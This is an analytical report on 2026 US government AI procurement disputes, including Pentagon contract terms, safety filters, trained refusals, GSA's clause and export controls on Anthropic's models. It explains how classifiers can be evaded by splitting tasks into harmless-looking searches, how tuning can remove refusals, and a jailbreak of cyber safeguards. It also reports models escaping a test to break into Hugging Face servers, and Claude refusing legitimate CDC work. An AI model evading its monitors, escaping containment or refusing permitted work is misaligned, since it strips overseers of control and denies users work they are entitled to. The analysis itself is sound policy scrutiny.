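Under the February text, the command would argue that the purchase is lawful and that its internal rules, such as written approval for each search, make the monitoring "constrained". The main obstacle is that the monitoring must have a foreign intelligence purpose. But Just Security points out that the administration has designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organizations, and that an American group with even a slight connection to one of them could then become a subject of foreign intelligence.

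OpenAI may not have understood this when it signed. A user on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale, and she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. A declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the Pentagon doing this kind of analysis. If OpenAI believed the analysis was illegal, it would have believed that "all lawful purposes" excluded it, while the Pentagon's lawyers could agree to the same wording and the Pentagon could continue the analysis.

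The amended text does much better on a profile of a named person, because it explicitly covers purchased data and such a profile is clearly deliberate. It does not require surveillance to be "mass", so on paper it is stricter than Anthropic's limit when the target is one person. Anthropic's limit is stronger in the first row because it does not depend on what the law allows or on whether the surveillance was intentional. However, "mass" has no settled legal meaning, and the two sides could have argued about how many people had to be surveilled to meet it.

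According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon insisted until the end of its talks with Anthropic that it be allowed to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If this is true, it is strange that the Pentagon agreed within days to forbid this use of OpenAI's models. It may have changed its mind under public criticism, or it may read the new sentences as Carson's imaginary lawyer does.

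None of the three texts settles how the company would find out that a command had made such a request.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI writes that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But Tillipman explains that under an ordinary procurement contract, a company in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards.

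Those rules don't cover "other transaction" agreements, which agencies often use for prototypes. Under these agreements, the two sides have only the remedies they negotiated. OpenAI did not disclose which kind of agreement it had signed, but it is probably an other transaction, because the February contract amends a prototype deal from July 2025 and Anthropic's parallel deal was an other transaction. If so, OpenAI's right to leave depends on clauses the public has not seen.

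Termination also comes only after the agency has built its profiles, and it ends every use of the model, including the proper ones. The government might not let the company leave. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran war, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A company also has to know about a violation before it can object. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. In practice, the limits depended on the Pentagon obeying them or on someone revealing that it hadn't. After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether his company's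 tools had played a part. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

### Monitoring from the cloud

OpenAI presents its technical controls as the answer to this weakness. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. Requests pass through what OpenAI calls its safety stack, the filters and trained behavior that detect or block misuse. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of requests or answers. OpenAI says it runs and updates these itself, has "full discretion" over them and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also work with the government.

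OpenAI also says that other AI companies have weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this claim about Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. thezvi says Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests, but the court's account, which the government did not dispute, is better evidence.

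Tillipman, who is critical of the agreement, accepts that the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection. A filter can stop a forbidden use as someone attempts it, which no contract clause can do. But she also raises the possibility that the stack will block a lawful use. The published text lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. In his January strategy memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and she thinks this can reasonably cover filters as well as contract terms. Unless an unpublished clause lets OpenAI make the final decision, the Pentagon could treat a filter that blocks lawful uses as a breach of contract.

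In early March, Altman told OpenAI staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore be willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By this reasoning, OpenAI can keep its filters as long as its models are better than its rivals' models. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May made that position harder to maintain.

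Filters also have technical limits. A classifier receives a request and some data, but not the reason for the request. A file of device numbers and coordinates may not show whose phones they are, and an analyst can split one large task into many small searches that each look harmless. OpenAI's engineers might notice what a filter misses if they work in the right office. The February contract allows OpenAI to place them in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, but their job there is to help the military use the system. The legible parts of the contract don't assign them to report on that use. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so the engineers could watch only a small part of the work.

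The cloud-only rule is also a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. *All Lawful Use* objects that a model on a server can steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. A weapon that depends on a data link is easier to jam and slower to react, so the rule probably still excludes some designs.

### Training the model to refuse

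A company can also train the model to refuse prohibited requests. Because the refusals are part of the model, they work even on a network the developer cannot see, without anyone filing a report or a lawyer or engineer stepping in.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from public health officials doing legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An email from Anthropic's later negotiations with the Pentagon described the problem as "now almost resolved", so it lasted until late 2025 or longer. Some of the refusals may have come from the commercial version's filters rather than the model itself. Either way, a federal agency could not get those prompts answered until the company helped.

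A model decides whether to refuse based on the conversation, so it can turn away a disease researcher and help a spy who words the request well. Trained refusals work because the model itself resists certain uses, which also alarms the government. The D.C. Circuit later upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company might train future versions of Claude to resist military uses.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a 79-page constitution that instructs Claude to refuse requests to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when they come from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee who refuses to break antitrust law.

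A president who wants to use force illegally at home has always needed many soldiers to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse. *All Lawful Use* argues that an army of machines that obey automatically would remove this check. A model that refuses such orders, as a conscientious soldier would, could restore part of the check, including against the model's own manufacturer.

But the constitution covers only Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the right to refuse does not extend to the military's version of Claude. This goes slightly further than Anthropic's statement, which leaves open the possibility that the military models learned some of the same values.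 No published document shows which values those models learned, and the protection is least certain for the military, the customer with the most power to abuse.

The constitution describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, but only tests can show how closely Claude follows it. A good test would need to include routine requests as well as obviously harmful ones. A model may easily refuse to plan a coup, but officials carrying one out would mostly ask for ordinary things, such as a list of addresses or a staff schedule. An order to profile people at a rally might reach the model as a request to clean up a spreadsheet.

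The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports a small, related trial in which the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military customer could lawfully make that request, and nothing about it suggested an illegitimate seizure of power. The refusal shows why the Pentagon would not want the consumer version.

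### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The same article reports that the Pentagon, by contrast, asked OpenAI for national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". An updated contract released through the lawsuit, numbered P00003, called them "OpenAI Mission Models" but did not specify which requests they should stop refusing.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with the company. But the lawsuit had sought only final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. Another document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text with the phrase was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and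 some days after that wrote that the text was not final. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but could not say when.

OpenAI's account may well be true, since government offices do release the wrong file. The signed contract of 27 February might have helped settle the question. It has a section with the same heading, about testing and refining the "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of that section's text.

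Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also mean that the model does not refuse an analyst's request just because it mentions a missile. Anthropic made a similar adjustment for Claude Gov, and the CDC's experience shows why a government customer would ask for one.

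If OpenAI did reject the phrase, it won a concession from the Pentagon without a public fight or a designation. But the request also shows that the Pentagon saw refusals as something to negotiate away. OpenAI had promised never to provide models with their "guardrails off", though a model with guardrails could still refuse very little.

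## Other suppliers and the spread of "any lawful use" terms

On 1 May 2026, about two months after OpenAI signed its deal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". That spring, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, tried to put an even broader term into its own AI contracts but gave up after contractors objected.

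### The eight agreements

The Pentagon's first press release named seven companies, so Martin (2026) counts only seven in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Oracle joined the list a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the final version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names all eight. The Pentagon has said little about what each company supplies, so the second column of the table is partly based on what each company sells.

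| Company | Likely contribution | What is public about its terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | xAI's Grok models | A February agreement, reportedly similar to OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT | A few paragraphs and some redacted paperwork |
| Google | Gemini models | Several clauses, through press reports |
| NVIDIA | Open models, and the chips that run them | Reportedly "any lawful purpose" |
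| Reflection | Open models | Only the Pentagon's own phrase |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Reportedly "any lawful purpose" |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Reportedly "any lawful purpose" |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and AI services | The company's announcement, which says "for lawful use" |

The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems that hold classified data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that it was unclear at the time whether all eight already had permission to operate at those levels. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that the department wanted proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure so that it would never again depend on one partner. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research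 group, called the expansion "long overdue". She argued that staff who can compare several models learn more quickly where each one makes mistakes.

The open models may weaken suppliers' bargaining position more than another closed model would. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so the Pentagon can run its own copy, retrain it and keep it even if the developer later objects. The developer may attach a usage policy, but it can't enforce it by tightening a filter or closing an account. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so they are more a fallback than a first choice, but a tolerable fallback still gives the Pentagon less to fear when a supplier threatens to leave.

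### What is known of Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed on Monday, 27 April, by amending a contract worth up to $200 million under which the Pentagon already used Gemini for unclassified work, as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) explains. The full contract is classified. What the public knows comes mostly from a report in The Information, which relied at least partly on an anonymous source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* and 9to5Google relay four main terms:

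- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The Pentagon should not use the models for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second term is weak if the reports are accurate. Lawyers who want to forbid something in a contract write "shall not", while "should not" reads more like a shared hope. The words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case a program that profiles millions of Americans would be acceptable as long as an officer supervised it. The third term lets the government judge which operations are lawful.

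The fourth term matters most for how any limit would work in practice. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, whereas Google apparently has to change its own on request. Google describes the deal as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, partly on its own infrastructure. It says it remains committed to the "consensus" against the two disputed uses, but a consensus gives it no contractual right to object.

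Less is known about xAI, which has published no contract text. Its agreement to put Grok on classified systems became public on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so he already had an agreement with a competitor when he made the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's.

### Senator Warren's questions

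On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the agreements beyond the words "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight contracts by 20 July. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how xAI's February language differed from what the eight companies signed. She also asked which companies had negotiated with the Pentagon without reaching an agreement.

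She also asked whether the Pentagon offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If it did, it objected less to limits themselves than to Anthropic, or to the way Anthropic argued for them. Otherwise, OpenAI's red lines probably mean less than OpenAI says.

Warren also questioned the choice of Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She asked whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, though she did not allege that they had. Warren openly opposes the administration and calls the war in Iran illegal, but her letter is still good evidence of how little a senator responsible for overseeing the military had been told two months after the announcement.

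The letter cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. By that account, the agreements were also a bargaining tool, because each company that signed made Anthropic's position look more unusual and its product easier to replace.

### How the companies' own limits loosened

The two largest suppliers of closed models had dropped their public bans well before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms in January 2026. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a general rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons, and said it wanted to permit national security work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of that year it had partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against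 drones.

Google followed in February 2025, when it revised its AI principles and removed a list of applications it would not pursue. It had published the list after its employees forced it out of Project Maven in 2018, and the list included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security.

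Anthropic had also loosened its policy for military customers, though it stopped at its two limits.

No order or statute required OpenAI and Google to make these changes. Both wanted government business, and both could cite Chinese competition as a reason. Published principles are also easy to abandon because a company can change them on its own, while changing a contract term requires the other party's consent. By the time the Pentagon made its demand, Google and OpenAI could accept it without breaking any public rule of their own against military work.

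### The employees' letters

Some employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI tried to restore the limits, urging their leaders in an open letter in February to stand with Anthropic. OpenAI still kept its Pentagon agreement and amended it only after a public backlash.

More than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April to ask him to refuse classified work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Google amended its contract the same day. According to Fortune, the company then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and planned to continue.

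In 2018 several thousand employees signed the letter against Maven, and Google gave way. Fewer people signed in 2026, which probably explains some of the difference, but Google's situation had also changed. Fortune points out that Google could now argue that nearly all its competitors had accepted the same wording and that refusing it carried serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's designation had shown that those risks were real. Employees who asked Google to refuse in April were asking it to risk similar treatment for a limit that xAI and OpenAI would probably not observe.

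After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February of that year from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon still gave it the classified agreement two months later. Declining to build a particular weapon seems much safer for a supplier than selling a general-purpose model with conditions attached. But refusing one project also achieves less, since a general model can later help with many projects the company never reviewed.

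### Military-tuned models

Vincent reports that by September the Pentagon had begun using "military-tuned" versions of frontier models, and that government-tuned versions had recently come online on GenAI.mil. She does not say what the tuning changed.

Developers generally tune a model for a particular customer by training it further on examples chosen for that customer. Each example slightly adjusts the weights, making the model more likely to give similar answers. Military examples might teach it abbreviations, report formats or how to read a logistics table. They might also teach it to answer questions about targets or explosives that the public version declines. Developers teach models to refuse largely by the same method, so further training can undo refusals, sometimes by accident.

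Tuning can both strengthen and weaken a vendor's ability to set limits. During tuning, the vendor gains some leverage because only its staff can retrain a closed model. They can remove the refusals that get in a soldier's way and keep others, such as a refusal to build lists of protesters. OpenAI's disputed contract language about "minimal refusal rates" may reflect an early version of this bargaining. Google has reportedly promised in advance to adjust its safeguards on request, which would give up part of that leverage if "settings and filters" includes the model's training.

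Outsiders can learn very little about the tuned model from the vendor's public product. Researchers can test how the public ChatGPT responds to a request to track dissidents, but the military version may respond differently. The vendor's published policies may not apply to that version either. The company also can no longer argue in a dispute that refusals are an inseparable part of its product.

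Vendors also have a legal reason to cooperate. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company trains restrictions into Claude. The same reasoning could more easily justify excluding a supplier that insists on keeping certain refusals than one that tunes its model to the Pentagon's specification.

If the government owns the tuned version of a model, a company that has a dispute with an agency cannot take back the work or offer the same version to anyone else. The Pentagon's contract terms on ownership are not public, but GSA's March draft would have given the government ownership of tuned versions in civilian purchases.

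### The GSA clause

GSA published its draft clause on 6 March, three days after Hegseth's formal designation of Anthropic. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government an "irrevocable" license to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The license would end with the contract, but the contractor could not revoke it earlier. The government would own any customized or fine-tuned version, while the contractor would keep the base model. The clause would override any conflicting vendor terms.

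The draft also said that an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. Together, these terms would probably have stopped a company from enforcing a usage policy with filters or account suspensions, but allowed refusals trained into the model. The D.C. Circuit's later concern about Anthropic was nearly the reverse, since it centered on training.

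Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have been an obvious target. That limit arguably matters more in civilian government than in the Pentagon, because civilian agencies police immigration and collect taxes. But the draft allowed an agency and a contractor to agree to revise the license for a particular order, so a company with a willing customer might have negotiated its limits back in.

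Contractors objected at once. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* pointed out that every modern foundation model has built-in guardrails, such as those against giving instructions for making weapons. The coalition asked whether agencies would stop buying models with such guardrails if they counted as discretionary policies. It wanted GSA to exempt refusals based on law, security and essential safety, but did not ask for a right to refuse lawful surveillance.

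Most of the coalition's other complaints were commercial. GSA's draft banned every foreign component, including open-source software whose origin nobody could trace. It also gave the government ownership of nearly everything a system produced and held contractors responsible for AI companies they had no power over. The coalition, whose members account for a large share of sales through GSA contracts, warned that suppliers would leave the market and prices would rise.

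GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and published a new draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. That wording suggests that an agency gets the same model as other customers, including its guardrails.

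The June draft was stricter about bias. The March version had required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles", which come from a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls woke AI. The June version required them to "ensure" compliance. It also removed the freedom to renegotiate the license order by order. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but asked for further changes. By August, companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA were complaining mainly about the bias rules and the treatment of open-source models, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

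GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA has not set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes from June, which include neither of the two dropped provisions.

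Most of the language on unbiased AI disappeared as well. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who had criticized OpenAI's contract, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

The government still has considerable power under the clause. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of EFF, told Will that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over any content they called ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than in earlier drafts. The clause also still overrides any contractor policies and terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final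 Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### Why GSA retreated and the Pentagon did not

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term, it lost the business to its competitors. Each company might have preferred that nobody sell AI for mass surveillance, but none could bring that about alone. A company that held out would lose revenue, and the Pentagon would get the capability anyway. Economists call this a collective action problem, and the threat of a designation made it worse by adding a penalty for whoever refused first.

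Suppliers seem to have obtained weaker terms as their number grew. OpenAI got sentences on surveillance added to its contract in early March, when the Pentagon had just ordered Claude's removal and needed a replacement. Google signed in April, when it was one of several suppliers, and reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. The comparison rests on two contracts that outsiders know only in part, but weaker terms are what one would expect as the buyer gained more choice.

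GSA's clause put contractors in a different position because it would have applied to all of them at once, so none could win a competitor's business by accepting it. They could also object together with little risk. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, whereas rivals that agree to refuse a customer risk being sued for an illegal boycott. A trade association can also file a comment on behalf of hundreds of members, so an angry official has no single company to punish.

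The content of the objections probably helped as well. Contractors told GSA that the clause was unworkable and would raise prices, which an agency responsible for buying cheaply has to take seriously. Anthropic, by contrast, told the Pentagon that some lawful uses were wrong or unsafe, and Hegseth had already made it policy to reject such claims. GSA has said in general terms that public comments led to its revisions. Judge Lin's suspension of the ban on Anthropic in late March and the White House's renewed talks with the company in April may also have contributed.

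The contractors' success does not affect the Pentagon's own AI contracts, where Hegseth's January memorandum still requires "any lawful use". NVIDIA and Microsoft, which pressed GSA for changes over the summer, had accepted the Pentagon's terms in May. GSA gave up a general license but did not give vendors a right to refuse anything. An agency can still define a contract's purpose very broadly if it finds a supplier willing to sign.

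Anthropic could still sell to civilian agencies after the Pentagon finished removing its models. Weeks later, on 27 October, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

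## Export controls and government review of new models

In the contract disputes, the executive branch was a customer arguing over how it could use a model. In June 2026 it also began to influence which models companies released and who got them first. President Trump invited companies to submit new models for review before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back a model at officials' request.

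### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" through which a developer could:

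- ask whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

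Industry had already won a concession. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days, and that the White House postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Axios reports that David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, also secured language avoiding a licensing regime. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

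This disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. J. Benton Heath also points out in Just Security that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without a statute to support it, and the order cites none.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. On 10 June Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of such models by a qualified third party, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

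Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. It did so within ninety minutes, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records. Anthropic's other models stayed available. An administration official told Axios that the newest models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

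On 26 June the government let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Federal agencies chose the partners, and Protect Democracy notes that the public was not told who they were or what the selection criteria were. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

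Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the original problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused.

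Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. The R Street Institute quoted a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers had only been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

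### Amazon's reported role

That another company reported a jailbreak is well established, since Sacks and the official who spoke to Axios both said so and Anthropic agreed that a tester had found one. The evidence that the company was Amazon is weaker because it is secondhand. Press reports identified the trusted partner as Amazon, and Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration about jailbreaks the day before the letter.

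If it was Amazon, rivalry is not an obvious motive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so a shutdown would cost it money. That makes a sincere security concern more likely. But Amazon had signed one of the Pentagon's classified agreements in May, which gave it a reason to help the government.

Amazon's report gave officials something they had apparently missed, or not thought serious, in their own review of Fable. In that sense, Amazon was a partner of the executive against Anthropic. By CEPA's account, Fable was unavailable within 24 hours of the complaint, which left little time to check the complaint. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies for the ones it finds. A company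 with more to gain than Amazon could use the same route to damage a competitor.

### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and without public comment, that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one to control access to an AI model or to try to bar every foreign national in the world.

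Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal citations odd. One is to a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. But that would not explain a ban that also covered a Canadian accountant. The other citation seems closer to what he was doing. It is to a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

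The Commerce Department can control only exports, but its rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that Anthropic was exporting any of three things.

| The supposed export | Argument for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them, so the control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff |
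| A dangerous answer | The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover help with hacking tools | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | A foreign company could collect enough answers to train a copy, a method called distillation | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and "potential access" to technology as no release |

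The letter seems to depend on the last theory, which the Harvard essay calls "a considerable stretch". The essay compares the theory with the rules on software. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it with a good deal of effort. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to get at a model. The rules also exempt widely disseminated software, and that exemption might have helped Anthropic.

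Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks it had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, unlike with the supply chain designation. But he points out that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use. Commerce was probably acting in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight", where Congress has been silent.

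Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little reason to rule on the challenge, much as the FBI's withdrawal did in Apple's case.

### The security case for the order

Officials had a serious argument for acting quickly. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. If a jailbreak removes the model's safeguards, anyone with an account may be able to use it for attacks, and a regulation that takes months to write comes too late. Sacks said the jailbreak in this case made a cyber weapon operable. Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's unwillingness to deal with the problem had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls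 on latest AI models*).

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is strongly critical but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The fear also became easier to understand in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, export controls would not have prevented that attack, because the models were running inside an American company.

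The order was poorly matched to the danger, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a Russian spy. Its ban on foreign employees also excluded some of the researchers who might have fixed the jailbreak. The order worked as a general recall only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality.

Officials also seem to have singled Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, they reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His post does not show that Lutnick shared his motive, but it made the security rationale harder to believe. Commerce published no technical evidence when it acted, so outsiders could not judge whether officials treated Anthropic differently because its model had a more serious jailbreak or because the company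 had a worse relationship with the government.

### Why Anthropic complied

Anthropic rejected officials' informal request to withdraw the model and then obeyed a formal order the same evening. It didn't take the Commerce Department to court, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and worked to get it lifted.

The most likely reason is that disobeying the export order would have been far more dangerous. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers while it sued over the Pentagon's designation, but the export order restricted what the company itself could do. If the Commerce Department was right about the law, every answer to a foreign user might have been a new violation.

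A lawsuit would also have been harder to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges are cautious about second-guessing urgent national security claims. A lawsuit also might not have ended the controls any sooner, since Anthropic waited 17 days for its first temporary order against the Pentagon's measures, about as long as the export controls lasted.

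Amodei's own views would also have made a lawsuit awkward. In his June essay he had argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and a secret letter based on another company's report provided no such protection. But the lack of protection is an objection to how officials used the power, while in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic thought the demand itself was wrong.

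### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

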